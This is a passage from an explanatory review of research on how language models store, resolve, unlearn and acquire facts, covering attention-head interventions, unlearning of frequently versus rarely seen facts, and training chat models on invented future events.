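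The researchers could also change which version won. For each person, they found the 30 attention heads that contributed most to each answer and discarded those that supported both. They then made the remaining heads for the losing answer five times as strong and ran the model again.

| Model | Answers switched, invented people | Answers switched, real subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 98.3% | 77.7% |
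| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.8% | 73.2% |
| OPT-2.7B | 99.8% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.0% | 55.5% |

Fewer heads supported only one answer when the subjects were real, which may help explain the lower rates. The models had probably encountered both answers in many other texts before the experiment.

The researchers also looked for heads that resolve conflicts in general. They selected heads that were important for at least half of the people and replaced their outputs with outputs from the copy without contradictions. This switched 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and at most 29% of answers about real subjects. They suggest that each version of a fact may have its own route to the output, and that the model gives the version with the stronger signal, rather than using a single mechanism to settle conflicts.

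These results concern where the model selects one of the two universities. It may store both in much earlier layers, in feed-forward networks that the intervention experiments did not examine. The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers, so it could miss a conflict there.

### Unlearning facts that appeared once or often

Someone might ask a developer to remove a fact from a model, for example to protect a person's privacy. Researchers call this unlearning. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether facts that appeared often in training are harder to unlearn.

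They followed the design of bioS to create 10,000 people, including their U.S. birth cities, and trained four models with 20 to 210 million parameters from scratch. They divided the people into four groups:

| Group | Share of people | Biographies in training | Questions in training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 50% | yes | yes | facts to protect during unlearning |
| Frequent | 16.7% | yes, ten times as many | no | facts to unlearn |
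| Infrequent | 16.7% | yes | no | facts to unlearn |
| Utility | 16.6% | yes | no | check for wider damage |

Before unlearning, the models completed biographies with about 99% accuracy. They scored about 80% on the questions they had not trained on, which were about three of the groups. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer, so an answer can get partial credit.

Krishnan and colleagues then trained the models to stop answering questions about either the frequent or the infrequent group. One of their methods, gradient ascent, is ordinary training in reverse. Leaving out some stabilising terms, it minimises

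$$L = \log p(a\mid q) - \alpha \log p(a'\mid q')$$

where $a$ is the answer to unlearn and $a'$ is an answer to keep. The first term makes the unwanted answer less likely, and the second protects the retained facts. Another method, SimNPO, also makes the answer less likely but pushes less hard as its probability falls. The last method trains the model to reply "I don't know".

Unlearning used only questions, so the biographies could serve as a separate test. When the smallest model unlearned employers by gradient ascent, its score on the target questions fell well below 20% for both frequent and infrequent people, so unlearning worked equally well by that measure. However, the model still completed the biographies of frequent people about 20 points more accurately than those of infrequent people. This gap also appeared in larger models and with SimNPO.

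Larger models suppressed the answers better while keeping more of the biographies. After being trained to say "I don't know", the models still completed at least 98% of the target biographies correctly, so the training had changed their replies but removed almost none of the facts.

Frequent people had more biographies than the others, and the extra biographies were worded differently. Varied wording makes facts easier to retrieve, so it may account for part of the result. Repeating an identical biography ten times would separate the effect of repetition from that of varied wording.

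### Telling a deleted fact from an unsaid one

Suppose a model no longer answers "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" A researcher with a full table can compare this failure with other scores:

| Questions about the target people | Their biographies | Questions about other people | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | the fact remains, but questions no longer elicit it |
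| wrong | right | wrong | the model has become worse at answering questions in general |
| wrong | wrong | right | the fact is gone, or neither test can reach it |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | the model has suffered wider damage |

The smallest model's score fell by 25% on questions about the utility group but by only 10% on their biographies. Unlearning therefore damaged its ability to answer questions more than its stored facts.

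Krishnan and colleagues tested what remains by giving the model the biography up to the missing attribute, which makes the attribute easier to recall. Their biographies always gave details in the same order, so the model may have lost the link from Anya to Meta while keeping a link to Meta from the details that come before it. A prompt with only her name would test for this.

The no-knowledge baseline provides a further check. If a model has really lost a person's birth city, its predictions should match those for someone it has never seen. With 200 equally likely cities, the right one should have a probability of about 0.5%. If unlearning pushes it down to one in a million, the model still distinguishes the right city from the others, and anyone who can inspect the probabilities might recover it by looking for an unusually low one. Scores based on word overlap can't detect this.

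Krishnan and colleagues repeated the experiment with real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. They chose capitals, book authors and zsRE facts, and counted how often the subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other. The median count for the frequent facts was more than 100 times that for the infrequent ones. They asked the model reworded questions, and also showed it each correct answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False".

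Frequent facts were again harder to unlearn. Even when the model stopped answering questions about them, its score on the true-or-false test stayed at 99% or higher. That test included only correct answers, so a model inclined to say "True" would also do well. But that inclination doesn't explain why scores fell further on infrequent facts. Frequent and infrequent real facts also differ in other ways. France is mentioned more often than Aruba, and the model has probably also learned many more facts connected with Paris than with Oranjestad.

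### Inserting invented events into chat models

Facts about invented people test whether a model can learn arbitrary details, but people also want models to learn about events and their consequences. For *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) wrote a table of fictional events set between 2030 and 2035, including elections, storms and sports tournaments. One row is (Typhoon Kael, wind speed, 130 knots), and another links the typhoon to floods in Okinawa in 2032.

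Because the events are set in the future, the facts are unlikely to contradict much of what a model has stored. The researchers counted Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of an edit and its original attribute. In MQuAKE's false facts, 38.4% of these pairs appear together in at least 1,000 articles, compared with 10.2% in CounterFact and 0.4% in the new table.

The main experiment inserted 542 facts about 29 events into Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 3 4B. GPT-4.1 turned the facts into 210 news articles and about 28,000 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The method, Synapse, trains a model on the articles, then trains it to favour the preferred answers, most of which include reasoning. About 40% of the questions have no known answer, and the preferred reply to these is to decline.

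Zheng and colleagues tested the models with 1,314 other questions:

- 536 asked for a single inserted fact, such as the wind speed of the typhoon.
- 389 required a chain of facts.
- 389 asked about consequences that the table does not state, such as how an event would affect an economy.

The table compares Synapse with the average of two methods that put new facts in the prompt.

| Model | Facts in the prompt | Synapse |
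|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 73.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.7% | 79.1% |

The prompt methods did better on single facts, averaging 90.9%. In 64% of the cases where the stronger prompt method beat Synapse, Synapse got a number wrong. Giving the Synapse models ten relevant facts in the prompt closed this gap. The prompt methods scored only 32.7% on consequences, about 54 points below Synapse.

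Some of that advantage may come from answering more often. The models with facts in the prompt declined 44% of the questions about consequences, while Synapse had trained its models not to decline answerable questions. An answer also counted as correct if it named one relevant cause and the right trend, which a model can sometimes infer from general knowledge of typhoons or recessions. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same generated material did not beat the stronger prompt method, so the material alone does not explain the gain.

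Zheng and colleagues measured damage to old knowledge by comparing training on the events alone with training that also included general examples. They tested the models on PopQA, which has questions about real people, places and works, and MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects.

| Model and test | Before | Events only | Events and general examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, PopQA | 33.0% | 26.8% | 31.1% |
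| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Pro | 44.5% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| OLMo 3, PopQA | 19.7% | 19.1% | 19.2% |
| OLMo 3, MMLU-Pro | 40.9% | 35.5% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 3, PopQA | 19.9% | 17.6% | 18.9% |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 38.9% | 34.1% | 36.5% |

The general examples worked much like replay, although they did not repeat the models' original training text. They partly reversed every drop in score, but none fully. The experiment inserted all the facts in one batch, so it didn't test whether a second batch would damage the first.

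The damage was much greater when new facts replaced old ones. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 100 false facts from a corrected version of MQuAKE. Accuracy on related questions whose answers should have stayed the same fell from 54.1% to 10.0%. When the training also included questions about unchanged facts, accuracy was 52.1%, and the model also learned the false facts slightly better.
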